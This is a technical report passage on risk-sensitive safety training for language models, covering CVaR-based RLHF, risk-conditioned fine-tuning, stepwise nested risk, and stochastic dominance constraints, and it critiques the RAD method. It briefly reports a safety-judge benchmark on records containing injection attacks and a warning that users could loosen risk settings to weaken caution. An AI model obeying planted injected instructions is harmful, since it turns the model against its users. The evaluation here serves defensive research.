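Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on two models that were already dated, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models continued texts rather than answering questions. In one task, the model completed a movie review and was rewarded for positive sentiment. In the other two, it continued online comments or web text and was rewarded for avoiding toxicity. The table gives GPT-2's average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

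| Task | GPT-2 before training | Standard RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are clearer than the sentiment gain. Across three training runs, the standard deviations on movie reviews were 0.37 for standard RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF, compared with below 0.08 on the toxicity tasks. GPT-J improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on movie reviews in a single run that covered only 70% of the training data.

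These figures describe a tail of prompts, which for movie reviews meant prompts that the sentiment model scored at −2.5 or lower. The table gives the average score of the responses to those prompts. A few terrible responses among many good ones would barely change that average, so the results do not show whether the worst responses improved.

Stricter training also helped on ordinary prompts. As the target share fell from 40% to 20%, the average reward over 5,000 movie-review samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76. This is surprising, since one would expect a policy trained on the average to have the best average. If the easy prompts have little left to gain, updates on the hard ones may raise the average more. The stricter policies' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of good reviews, rose from 46.3 to 48.6, so they may also have moved further from the original model.

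High-scoring texts were not always sensible. One prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, then broke off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment model scored this continuation 0.69 and the one from standard RLHF −1.50.

### Useless answers and dangerous answers in one tail

An assistant's reward has to cover more than sentiment. If a single score represents both helpfulness and harm, its tail contains two different kinds of failure. Suppose that a policy has ten equally likely outcomes and that its score is reward minus cost:

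| Outcome | Reward | Cost | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary answers | 2 | −5 | 7 |
| A useless answer to a harmless question | −12 | −5 | −7 |
| A detailed answer to a dangerous request | 7 | 12 | −5 |

At level 0.9 the tail contains only the useless answer, so training improves that answer but not the dangerous one. The cost of the dangerous answer could rise from 12 to 14 without changing the tail average, because the answer's helpfulness offsets part of its harm. Doubling the weight on cost would rank the dangerous answer last, but a developer would have to know the right weight in advance.

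Keeping the two scores apart solves this problem. The developer maximizes the average reward and limits the CVaR of the cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \tau.$$

In the example, the CVaR of the cost at level 0.9 is 12, and it comes entirely from the dangerous answer. Making the useless answer better or worse does not change the CVaR.

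The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula turns this limit into a penalty on individual responses. With a multiplier $\lambda$ and a threshold $b$, each response contributes

$$r(x,y) - \frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\big(c(x,y) - b\big)_+$$

to the objective, apart from the KL penalty and terms that are the same for every response. At level 0.9, each point of cost above $b$ lowers the score by $10\lambda$. Costs below $b$ have no effect, so a policy cannot pay for a dangerous answer by making safe answers safer still, as it can under a limit on the average.

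Maximizing a tail average of reward also sets no acceptable level of harm. Training keeps sacrificing other goals to improve the tail, even when the tail is already safe enough, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy ends up safe. A limit on the cost requires the developer to state the acceptable level, and once the policy meets that level, training can improve helpfulness.

### One policy for many risk levels

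RA-RLHF fixes the risk level before training, so a developer who wants a strict model for medical advice and a looser one for fiction has to train two. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy $\pi(y \mid x, p)$ that takes the tail share as an input. Users can then choose the share when they run the model. The objective averages over tail shares and prompts:

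$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[T_p(G)\big], \qquad G = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Liu and colleagues do not sort a batch to find the tail. They use the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for rewards,

$$T_p(G) = \max_\eta \Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G)_+\big]\Big\},$$

and train a second network to predict the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and tail share. In every round, they draw prompts and tail shares at random, sample several responses for each pair, and update both networks. A response above the threshold pushes the threshold up by 1 unit, and one below pushes it down by $1/p - 1$ units. At $p = 0.1$ these are 1 and 9, which balance when one response in ten lies below.

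The policy update treats all responses above the threshold alike. A response 3 points below the threshold loses 30 points at $p = 0.1$ but only 6 at $p = 0.5$.

Liu and colleagues feed the tail share into the model by adding five sets of extra parameters to the attention layers, which a small gating network mixes according to the share. This adds 0.74 million parameters to a 70-million-parameter model. Using one set instead of five lowered the tail scores on the harm task by 7.6% on average, while using sixteen raised them by only 0.4%. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well, even with training.

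The objective computes a tail average for each prompt and then takes the mean over prompts, so low-cost prompts can offset high-cost ones. Suppose nine of ten equally common prompts always lead to a cost of 0 and the tenth always leads to a cost of 100. Each prompt's CVaR equals its constant cost, so the mean is 10, but the CVaR of all responses together is 100 at level 0.9. The per-prompt version is more sensitive to rare bad answers to otherwise safe prompts. Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF as using this objective too, although its algorithm selects the worst responses from a batch of different prompts.

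The KL term in $G$ can also put a response in the tail. With $\beta = 0.1$, even a harmless response loses 3 points if the policy makes it $e^{30}$ times as likely as the reference does.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, on movie reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and a task in which the model must avoid harm in 19 categories. The training shares were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the test shares fell between them. The table gives results for the harm task as average negative cost over the worst responses, so higher values are safer.

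| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Mixed outputs of two RA-RLHF models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| RA-RLHF trained separately for each share | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
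| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single policy almost matched the separately trained models. Liu and colleagues used the language model Gemma 4 31B as an independent judge, and it rated the separately trained models higher in only 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on this task.

But on the harm task, the strictest RA-RLHF model did nearly as well at every risk level, trailing the risk-conditioned policy by 0.02 to 0.06 points, with standard deviations around 0.2. This suggests that a developer could train one strict model and leave out the adjustable risk setting. A looser setting should make the model more helpful, but the harm task does not measure helpfulness. The movie-review results are weak evidence of a benefit. Over the worst 80% of outcomes, the risk-conditioned policy scored 0.90 and the strictest RA-RLHF model scored 0.79, with standard deviations of 0.20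 and 0.25.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the risk level. They also warn that users could select a looser setting to weaken the model's caution, and recommend that developers of high-stakes applications restrict the range of available settings.

### Risk applied at every token

RA-RLHF and risk-conditioned fine-tuning both use static measures, applied to finished responses. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so a developer can also apply the risk measure recursively during generation. The cost of the finished response becomes the value of the last state, and the value of each earlier state is the CVaR of the values that may follow:

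$$V(s_T) = c(x,y), \qquad V(s_t) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. This is a dynamic measure, also called a nested one.

Static and nested CVaR can give very different values. Suppose that a harmful response has a cost of 100 and any other response has a cost of 0, and that a response is harmful only if the model chooses two particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10%. Harm then occurs in 1% of responses, which is a tenth of the worst 10%, so the static CVaR at level 0.9 is 10. The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the end of the response. Once the model has chosen the first token, the worst 10% of continuations all have a cost of 100, so the CVaR at that point is 100. At the step before, the worst 10% of choices all lead to that point, so the nested CVaR is also 100.

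The nested measure assigns a high risk to the first bad token, when the model can still choose another, but it hardly distinguishes rare harm from harm that almost never happens. If the harmful response required ten such tokens in a row, its probability would be one in ten billion, but the nested CVaR would still be 100.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, prefer nested measures because they fit the step-by-step equations of reinforcement learning. Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), maximizes helpfulness under a limit on nested cost. For a fixed multiplier, they derive the best probabilities for the next token $z$:

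$$\pi^*(z \mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^r(s_t,z) - \lambda\, Q^c(s_t,z)}{(1+\lambda)\beta}\right).$$

$Q^r$ and $Q^c$ are the risk-adjusted future reward and cost of choosing that token. The minus sign shown here before the cost matches the derivation. The theorem that follows has a plus sign instead, which would make harmful tokens more likely.

In practice RSA builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), and it neither computes these quantities nor adjusts $\lambda$ during training. DPO learns from pairs of responses without a reward model, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a reference policy. RSA does this first with helpfulness comparisons, which produces a helpful model $\pi_r$, and then with safety comparisons, using $\pi_r$ as the reference. One version also averages the weights of the two resulting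 models, so the developer can choose how much safety to trade for helpfulness.

The risk measure enters the second stage through an extra term for each response:

$$\sum_t \Phi_{z \sim \pi_r}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_r(z \mid s_t)}{\pi(z \mid s_t)}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is either CVaR or the entropic risk measure, which weights outcomes exponentially. If $\Phi$ were a plain average, the term would be a KL penalty. The theory uses the log-ratio as a proxy for cost, but the term contains no harm score, so it directly controls how far the new policy moves from the earlier one. Risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO), an earlier method from 2025, also uses nested risk measures but learns from one kind of preference and has no separate safety stage.

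Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, judged the answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-team prompts. RSA balanced helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF, Ra-DPO and SACPO, a two-stage method without a risk measure, and its safety scores varied less than theirs. These results are encouraging, but the evaluation did not report a CVaR, and with one answer to each of the 83 red-team prompts, the worst 10% would be about eight answers.

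They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on R-Judge, where a model classifies records of multi-turn interactions as safe or unsafe. The table covers records with injection attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe records that it classifies as safe. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

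| Method | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 59.0% | 71.5% | 34.1% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

RSA has the best F1 scores, but a model that flagged every record would reach about 65%, since about 48% of the records were unsafe, judging from the three columns together. Only the two RSA models beat that. The CVaR version is the more convincing of the two because it alone improved on the original model in both recall and specificity, though it still flagged about half of the safe records. The test also measures whether a model recognizes danger, which is a different skill from not producing harmful text.

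### Why the gradient is noisy

At level 0.9, a batch of 200 responses leaves only 20 for the update. All else equal, an average over 20 responses has a standard error about 3.2 times that of an average over 200. Estimating the threshold from the same small sample adds further error. The model must still generate all 200 responses, so nine tenths of that work contributes little or nothing to the update.

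RA-RLHF reduces the noise mainly by using the whole batch in early iterations, so the policy already performs fairly well by the time the tail becomes small. Chaudhary and colleagues took this schedule from a 2022 algorithm by Ido Greenberg and co-authors. That algorithm also samples difficult cases more often and corrects for this with weights, whereas RA-RLHF draws its prompts in the usual way.

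The threshold network in risk-conditioned fine-tuning addresses the problem more directly by learning the threshold from many prompts and earlier batches. With eight responses to a prompt, the worst 10% is less than one response, so sorting them gives a poor estimate of the threshold. The policy also shares most of its parameters across risk levels, so responses sampled at loose levels help train it for strict ones.

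The noise remains, though. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for the threshold update that grows with $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the smallest tail share in training. Moving from the worst 50% to the worst 5% makes the bound on the squared error 100 times larger. Part of the bound shrinks only with more prompts, not with more responses to each prompt.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so RSA can calculate the CVaR over tokens exactly, without sampling the tail. But RSA learns about harm from a fixed set of comparisons, and the exact calculation can't make up for a rare kind of harm that is missing from that set.

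Separating reward from cost also helps. When training limits the CVaR of the cost, all 200 responses in the batch still contribute to the reward part of the gradient, and only the penalty depends on the worst 20.

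## Stochastic dominance: comparing whole distributions of harm

Limits on CVaR and other spectral risk measures depend on a level or weight curve that the developer has to choose. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing two policies at every level. It also requires the trained policy to match a second policy, usually the reference policy, instead of meeting a fixed limit such as −10.

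### First-order dominance

Let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the costs of two policies. Policy A is safer than policy B at first order if any one of these conditions holds, in which case they all do:

- Distribution functions: $P(C_A > t) \le P(C_B > t)$ for every threshold $t$.
- Quantiles: $Q_A(q) \le Q_B(q)$ for every level $q$ between 0 and 1.
- Disutilities: $\mathbb{E}[u(C_A)] \le \mathbb{E}[u(C_B)]$ for every function $u$ that never falls as the cost rises.

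The disutility $u$ expresses how bad someone considers each cost. One person might consider a cost of 60 three times as bad as a cost of 20, and another a thousand times as bad. If A is safer at first order, neither has a reason to prefer B, nor does anyone else who thinks more harm is never better.

The equivalence follows from the fact that the distribution function and the quantile function are the same curve with the axes exchanged, so ordering one also orders the other. Expected disutility is the area under $u(Q(q))$, so lowering the quantiles cannot raise it. Conversely, if $u$ is 1 for costs above $t$ and 0 otherwise, its expectation is $P(C > t)$, so an ordering that holds for every disutility also holds for the probability of exceeding any threshold.

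*Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) mentions another equivalent condition, which is that the two policies' outcomes can be paired so that A's is never the worse of the two. Pairing them by rank does this. The paired responses need not answer the same prompt, so A can be safer at first order and still give worse answers to some prompts.

Most of this literature deals with returns, where more is better, and one return "dominates" another if it tends to be larger. When the same definition is applied to costs, the more harmful policy is the dominant one. Chittepu and colleagues keep this definition, so in their notation safe training aims to make the reference policy's costs dominate the trained policy's. In this report, "safer" always means lower costs.

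### Second-order dominance

First-order dominance compares how often costs exceed a threshold. The second-order version compares how far they exceed it on average. Policy A is safer than B at second order if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C_A - t)_+\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(C_B - t)_+\big] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Mathematicians call this the increasing convex order because it holds exactly when all nondecreasing, convex disutilities rank the two distributions the same way. Convexity means that each additional point of cost matters at least as much as the one before.

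Second-order dominance also holds exactly when A's CVaR is no higher than B's at every level. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, proved this for returns, using the name "tail value-at-risk" for the average of the worst outcomes. One direction follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, where the costs enter only through their average excess over the trial threshold $b$. If A's average excess is no higher at any $b$, its minimum cannot be higher either. The other direction uses

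$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \int_\alpha^1 \big(Q(q) - t\big)\,dq = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\,(1-\alpha)\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - t\big),$$

where the expression on the right counts as zero at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is largest when it covers exactly the levels at which the quantile exceeds $t$, and it then equals the average excess. If A's CVaR is no higher at any level, A's maximum is no higher either.

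One policy is safer than another at second order exactly when its risk is at least as low under every spectral risk measure, including the mean. This holds because spectral risk measures are mixtures of CVaRs.

At first order, exchanging the two policies adapts the definition for returns to costs. At second order, the same exchange gives a condition on the wrong end of the distribution. It requires that, for every share $p$, the average cost of A's best $p$ outcomes be no higher than B's. The candidate policy from the running example passes this test against the reference policy, because its nine costs of −20 outweigh its cost of 60 in every such average. The correct method is to change the sign of the costs and treat them as returns.

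### What first-order dominance adds

First-order dominance holds exactly when $\int_0^1 w(q)\,(Q_B(q) - Q_A(q))\,dq$ is nonnegative for every nonnegative weight function $w$, whether or not the weights rise with cost. If A's quantile is no higher than B's at any level, no such weighting can favour B. If A's quantile is higher at some level, it is also higher just below that level, because quantile functions are left-continuous, so a weight function concentrated there favours B.

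Spectral measures only use weights that never decrease as costs rise. First-order dominance is therefore stricter than necessary for controlling all spectral measures, although Chittepu and colleagues use it for that purpose. The following table shows the difference by adding a third policy, with nine costs of 1 and one of 10, to the running example.

| | Reference policy | Candidate policy | Flatter policy |
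|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of nine outcomes | 0 | −20 | 1 |
| Cost of the tenth outcome | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Mean | 2 | −12 | 1.9 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 4 | −4 | 2.8 |
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Share of outcomes with positive cost | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The flatter policy is safer than the reference policy at second order, so it improves on it under every spectral measure. Yet it has a higher cost at nine tenths of the quantile levels, and 100% of its responses have a positive cost, compared with 10% for the reference policy. First-order dominance would rule out such an increase, but second-order dominance allows it because counting unsafe responses corresponds to a disutility that jumps at zero and then stays flat, which is not convex.

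Whether the stricter condition is worth having depends on what the developer wants to prevent. The flatter policy may well be an improvement if the concern is a rare catastrophe, but it is much worse if every response with harm above zero violates a rule.

### Policies that neither order can rank

Both orders are partial, so for many pairs of policies, neither is safer than the other. This is true of the reference and candidate policies, because their quantile curves cross at level 0.9 and their CVaRs cross at level 0.7. In general, when neither policy is safer at first order, some people with different disutilities would disagree about which is better.

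But a ranking can also fail because of differences too improbable to matter. Suppose both policies have normally distributed costs, with a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of 11 for A, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for B. A's quantiles are higher than B's only at more than 50 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about $10^{-545}$, but this is enough to prevent either order from ranking A as safer.

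For normally distributed costs, second-order dominance requires a policy's mean and standard deviation to be no higher than the other policy's. First-order dominance also requires the standard deviations to be equal, because normal quantile curves with different spreads always cross. A policy with the same mean as another and a smaller spread is therefore safer under second-order dominance but not under first-order dominance.

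Weaker orders can rank more pairs of policies. The third-order version compares the average squared excess over a threshold $t$, $\mathbb{E}[(C-t)_+^2]$, and *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) studies such orders. They have a serious drawback for safety, because a policy that passes only the third-order test has a higher CVaR than the other policy at some level.

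### Rescaling the cost

A cost model learns from comparisons, which contain more information about which of two responses is more harmful than about how much more harmful it is. The model infers the size of the gap from the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Comparisons contain almost no information about the size of large gaps. At a gap of 10 points, the formula already predicts that annotators will label the higher-cost response as more harmful 99.995% of the time, so their choices can hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 40.

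First-order dominance does not depend on these distances. Rescaling the cost by an increasing function $g$ changes each quantile from $Q(q)$ to $g(Q(q))$, so the policy with the lower quantile before rescaling still has the lower one afterwards. VaR is a single quantile, so rescaling preserves VaR rankings too.

Spectral measures lack this property. CVaR at level 0.8 ranks the candidate as riskier than the reference policy. Converting each cost $c$ into $\sigma(c)$, the probability that the response is unsafe under the cost model's loss, changes the nine ordinary outcomes to 0.5 for the reference policy and almost 0 for the candidate, and the tenth outcome to almost 1 for both. CVaR at level 0.8 is then 0.75 for the reference policy and 0.5 for the candidate, so the ranking reverses even though the responses are the same. The ranking by mean can also reverse. Cubing every cost changes the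 reference policy's mean from 2 to 800 and the candidate's from −12 to 14,400.

Second-order dominance still holds after an increasing, convex rescaling of the costs, which stretches the high ones, but it may not hold after a rescaling that compresses them. Converting the costs to probabilities gives the flatter policy a mean of 0.76 and the reference policy a mean of 0.55, so the flatter policy is no longer safer at second order.

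This is a strong argument for first-order dominance in safe RLHF, where the size of a high cost is the least certain part of the score. It applies only if the cost model ranks the responses correctly. If the model gives a dangerous answer a lower cost than a harmless one, no increasing function of the cost will correct the mistake.

### Dominance as a constraint

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced problems in which one maximizes an objective while the outcome has to dominate a given benchmark. Their example was an investor choosing a portfolio. For safe RLHF, the second-order version would be

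$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[(C_\pi - t)_+\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(C_{\text{ref}} - t)_+\big] \;\text{ for every } t.$$

A policy that improves the mean enormously still fails if its average excess over a single threshold rises. There are infinitely many constraints, one for each threshold, and each needs its own multiplier. The single number $\lambda$ therefore becomes a distribution of nonnegative weight over thresholds, $\mu$. Adding up the weighted constraints gives

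$$\int \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(C_\pi - t)_+\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(C_{\text{ref}} - t)_+\big]\Big)\,\mu(dt) = \mathbb{E}[u(C_\pi)] - \mathbb{E}[u(C_{\text{ref}})], \qquad u(c) = \int (c-t)_+\,\mu(dt).$$

The multiplier $u$ is nondecreasing and convex, so it is a disutility function. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved the corresponding result for returns, where the multipliers are concave, nondecreasing utility functions. Apart from the KL penalty, training would then maximize $r - u(c)$ for each response, while $u$ adjusts to penalize whichever costs violate the constraint.

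The constraints discussed earlier differ from this one only in the shape of $u$. A limit on the mean makes $u$ the straight line $\lambda c$, and a limit on CVaR makes it flat up to the threshold $b$ and linear above it. For a fixed $u$, the best policy has the form given for LARA, with $u(c)$ in place of $\lambda c$. A first-order constraint allows $u$ to be any nondecreasing function, including one with jumps.

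One can also write the second-order constraint in terms of quantiles, with one condition for each quantile level. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory* (2004) shows that the multipliers are then functions that weight outcomes by rank. For costs, these weights never decrease as outcomes get worse, so the multiplier is a risk spectrum up to a constant factor. The optimization finds the spectrum under which the policy compares worst with the reference, so the developer doesn't have to choose one in advance.

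A first-order constraint is easier to handle for a language model than for a portfolio, because mixing two acceptable portfolios can produce an unacceptable one. A language model chooses responses at random, and the probability that its cost exceeds $t$ is a weighted sum of the response probabilities. If two policies meet the constraint, so does a policy that picks one of them at random for each prompt. The same is true of second-order constraints. Training a neural network is still not a convex problem, because the response probabilities depend nonlinearly on the parameters.

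### Enforcing the constraint from samples

When the distributions are estimated from samples, only finitely many thresholds matter. Traditional methods turn a second-order constraint into a linear program and a first-order constraint into a mixed-integer program, which is harder to solve because it also contains yes-or-no variables. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of samples $N$, because there is one for the excess of each outcome over each threshold. With 512 samples, there are about 262,000.

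A Google-led team, separate from the one behind Safe RLHF, reduced both memory and computation to roughly linear growth in $N$ (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2022, *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*). Their algorithm, light-SD, repeatedly draws samples from the current solution and the benchmark, finds the sampled values at which the solution violates the constraint, and takes a gradient step against a disutility built from those values.

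Translated to costs, a batch that matched the running example exactly would contain the values −20, 0, 20 and 60. The candidate's average excess is 6 over a threshold of 0 and 4 over a threshold of 20, compared with 2 and 0 for the reference policy. Light-SD would average the two violated thresholds into

$$u(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c_+ + (c-20)_+\big).$$

This function gives the cost of 60 a penalty of 50 and the costs of −20 no penalty, whereas a limit on the mean would penalize harm less.

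At first order, $u$ is a step function with zero slope almost everywhere, so light-SD smooths it. A policy gradient would not need the smoothing, because it changes the probabilities of responses and uses $u$ only as a score.

Light-SD enforces dominance only approximately. In theory, the multiplier can grow without limit until the violation disappears. Dai, Xue and colleagues keep its total weight fixed because they could not learn an unbounded function reliably from samples. This turns the constraint into a penalty, so a solution can keep a small violation if it improves the objective enough. A larger weight reduces the violation that can remain but requires more samples.

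Their smallest experiment shows how restrictive each order is. It used 22 years of returns on eight assets, and the benchmark was an equally weighted portfolio that returned 10.6% a year on average. The best portfolio under the second-order constraint returned 11.00%, while the best under the first-order constraint returned only 10.65%. Light-SD found the second-order optimum. At first order, its return was within 0.19% of the optimum in relative terms, but even with only 22 observations it violated the constraint at 5.37% of thresholds. That percentage does not measure how large the violations were.

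Light-SD did better than the older methods on larger problems, with up to 100 stocks or 100 regions in a delivery network. The older methods could use at most 512 samples within the one-hour time limit, while light-SD drew new samples throughout.

### Dominance as an objective

Two solutions can both satisfy a constraint relative to a fixed benchmark and have the same objective value even though one dominates the other, so the optimization may return the worse one. Cen and colleagues point out this problem and make dominance itself the goal. Because there may be no solution that dominates all the others, they look for one that no other solution dominates by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$.

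Their method, Learning with Stochastic Dominance (LSD), measures the largest violation over an interval of thresholds. For costs it is

$$\Omega(A,B) = \max_{t \in [a,b]} \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[(C_A-t)_+\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(C_B-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

If $\Omega(A,B)$ is negative, A is better than B by some margin at every threshold in the interval. In the running example, $\Omega$ is 4 for the candidate against the reference policy and 14 the other way round, so neither dominates the other.

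LSD uses the current model as the benchmark. It trains until the new model improves on the benchmark by about $\varepsilon/2$ at every threshold, then makes the new model the benchmark and repeats. The average excess cannot fall below zero, so the benchmark can be replaced only a limited number of times, and the algorithm stops when it can no longer make such an improvement. Cen and colleagues prove that the total number of steps grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the proof assumes that outcomes are a concave function of the parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks.

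The interval's upper end $b$ has to lie below the worst costs that the model produces. If $b$ were above every cost, the average excess there would already be zero, no model could improve on it, and the algorithm would stop at once. This is a problem for safety because, beyond $b$, the method controls only the average excess, and a few responses could become much worse if others became better.

The experiments were small and did not involve language models. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, LSD reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for ordinary training, and lowered the average test loss from 0.339 to 0.293. In a simulated walk along a cliff, LSD and a standard policy-gradient method both earned an average return of about 0.48, but the LSD agent fell less often. These results suggest that dominance can reduce risk with little loss of average performance.

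Safe RLHF still fits the constrained form better. If LSD minimized the cost distribution alone, training might end with a model that refuses every request, because such a model could have very low costs at every level. A constraint keeps helpfulness as the objective and uses the reference policy to set how much harm is acceptable. The choice of reference policy is therefore decisive, because if its tail is already dangerous, a trained policy can satisfy the constraint with an equally dangerous tail.

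## What the RAD constraint demands and what it permits

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, keeps Safe RLHF's reward and KL penalty but replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint that compares the cost distributions of the trained policy and the reference policy. They call this a first-order dominance constraint, but their formula is weaker than dominance. It requires the trained policy to be much safer than the reference at some levels of the distribution and doesn't limit how much worse it may be at others.

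### The constraint

Let $Q_\theta$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ be the cost quantiles of the trained policy and the reference policy. RAD solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G^+_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

$G^+_w$ is the improvement gap. The subscript $+$ sets negative differences to zero, so the integral covers only the quantile levels at which the trained policy is safer. With equal weights, $w(q) = 1$, the gap is the area between the two quantile curves wherever the trained policy's curve is lower. The threshold $\kappa$ is in units of cost, and Chittepu and colleagues set it to 10.

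The deterioration gap covers the remaining levels:

$$G^-_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_\theta(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+\, dq.$$

With equal weights, the trained policy is safer at first order exactly when $G^-$ is zero, but RAD's constraint does not contain $G^-$. A large improvement gap proves only that the trained policy is better at some levels, and it could still be worse at others.

The constraint also rejects some policies that dominance accepts. For example, a policy that lowers every cost by 5 is safer at every level, but its improvement gap is only 5.

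Cen and colleagues point out that dominance is hard to compute with because it involves a continuum of comparisons, and an integral reduces these to a single number that one multiplier can control. Integrating either gap would do this.

With equal weights, a one-point reduction counts the same at the median as in the worst hundredth of responses. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the tail matters most in many applications, so the developer should be able to give high quantiles more weight. They take $w$ from the spectral risk measures, so each version of the constraint corresponds to one measure of risk. The weights should integrate to 1, because otherwise the meaning of $\kappa$ changes. The weights in the printed Wang formula integrate to about 2.85, so a threshold of 10 is equivalent to a threshold of about 3.5 on normalized weights.

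### From the two gaps to spectral risk

Any number $z$ equals $z_+ - (-z)_+$. Setting $z = Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)$, multiplying by $w(q)$ and integrating gives

$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\theta) = G^+_w - G^-_w.$$

By Proposition 2 of the RAD paper, the fall in spectral risk from the reference policy to the trained one equals the improvement gap minus the deterioration gap.

Corollary 3 follows at once. If the improvement gap is at least $\kappa$, then

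$$\rho_w(C_\theta) \le \rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa + G^-_w.$$

If the deterioration gap is zero, the risk falls by at least $\kappa$. With CVaR weights at level 0.9, a zero gap requires only that no quantile above the 0.9 level gets worse, because lower levels have zero weight. Chittepu and colleagues also note that the risk still falls if the gap is positive but smaller than $\kappa$, though perhaps by less than $\kappa$.

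Without a bound on the deterioration gap, though, the corollary guarantees nothing, because the last term can be arbitrarily large. A policy can then satisfy the constraint while its spectral risk rises.

### The constraint applied to the running example

In the running example, the candidate policy lowers nine of ten outcomes from 0 to −20 and raises the tenth from 20 to 60. With equal weights, its improvement gap is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ and its deterioration gap is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$. It therefore meets the constraint at $\kappa = 10$, although the cost of its worst tenth has tripled. The table repeats the calculation for other weights. This example and the ones below follow from the RAD paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

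| Weights | Improvement gap | Deterioration gap | Change in spectral risk | Meets $\kappa = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean) | 18.00 | 4.00 | −14.00 | Yes |
| Linear | 16.20 | 7.60 | −8.60 | Yes |
| Power, $\lambda = 2$ | 14.58 | 10.84 | −3.74 | Yes |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 3$ | 14.54 | 10.91 | −3.63 | Yes |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 5$ | 12.08 | 15.85 | +3.77 | Yes |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.00 | 40.00 | +40.00 | No |

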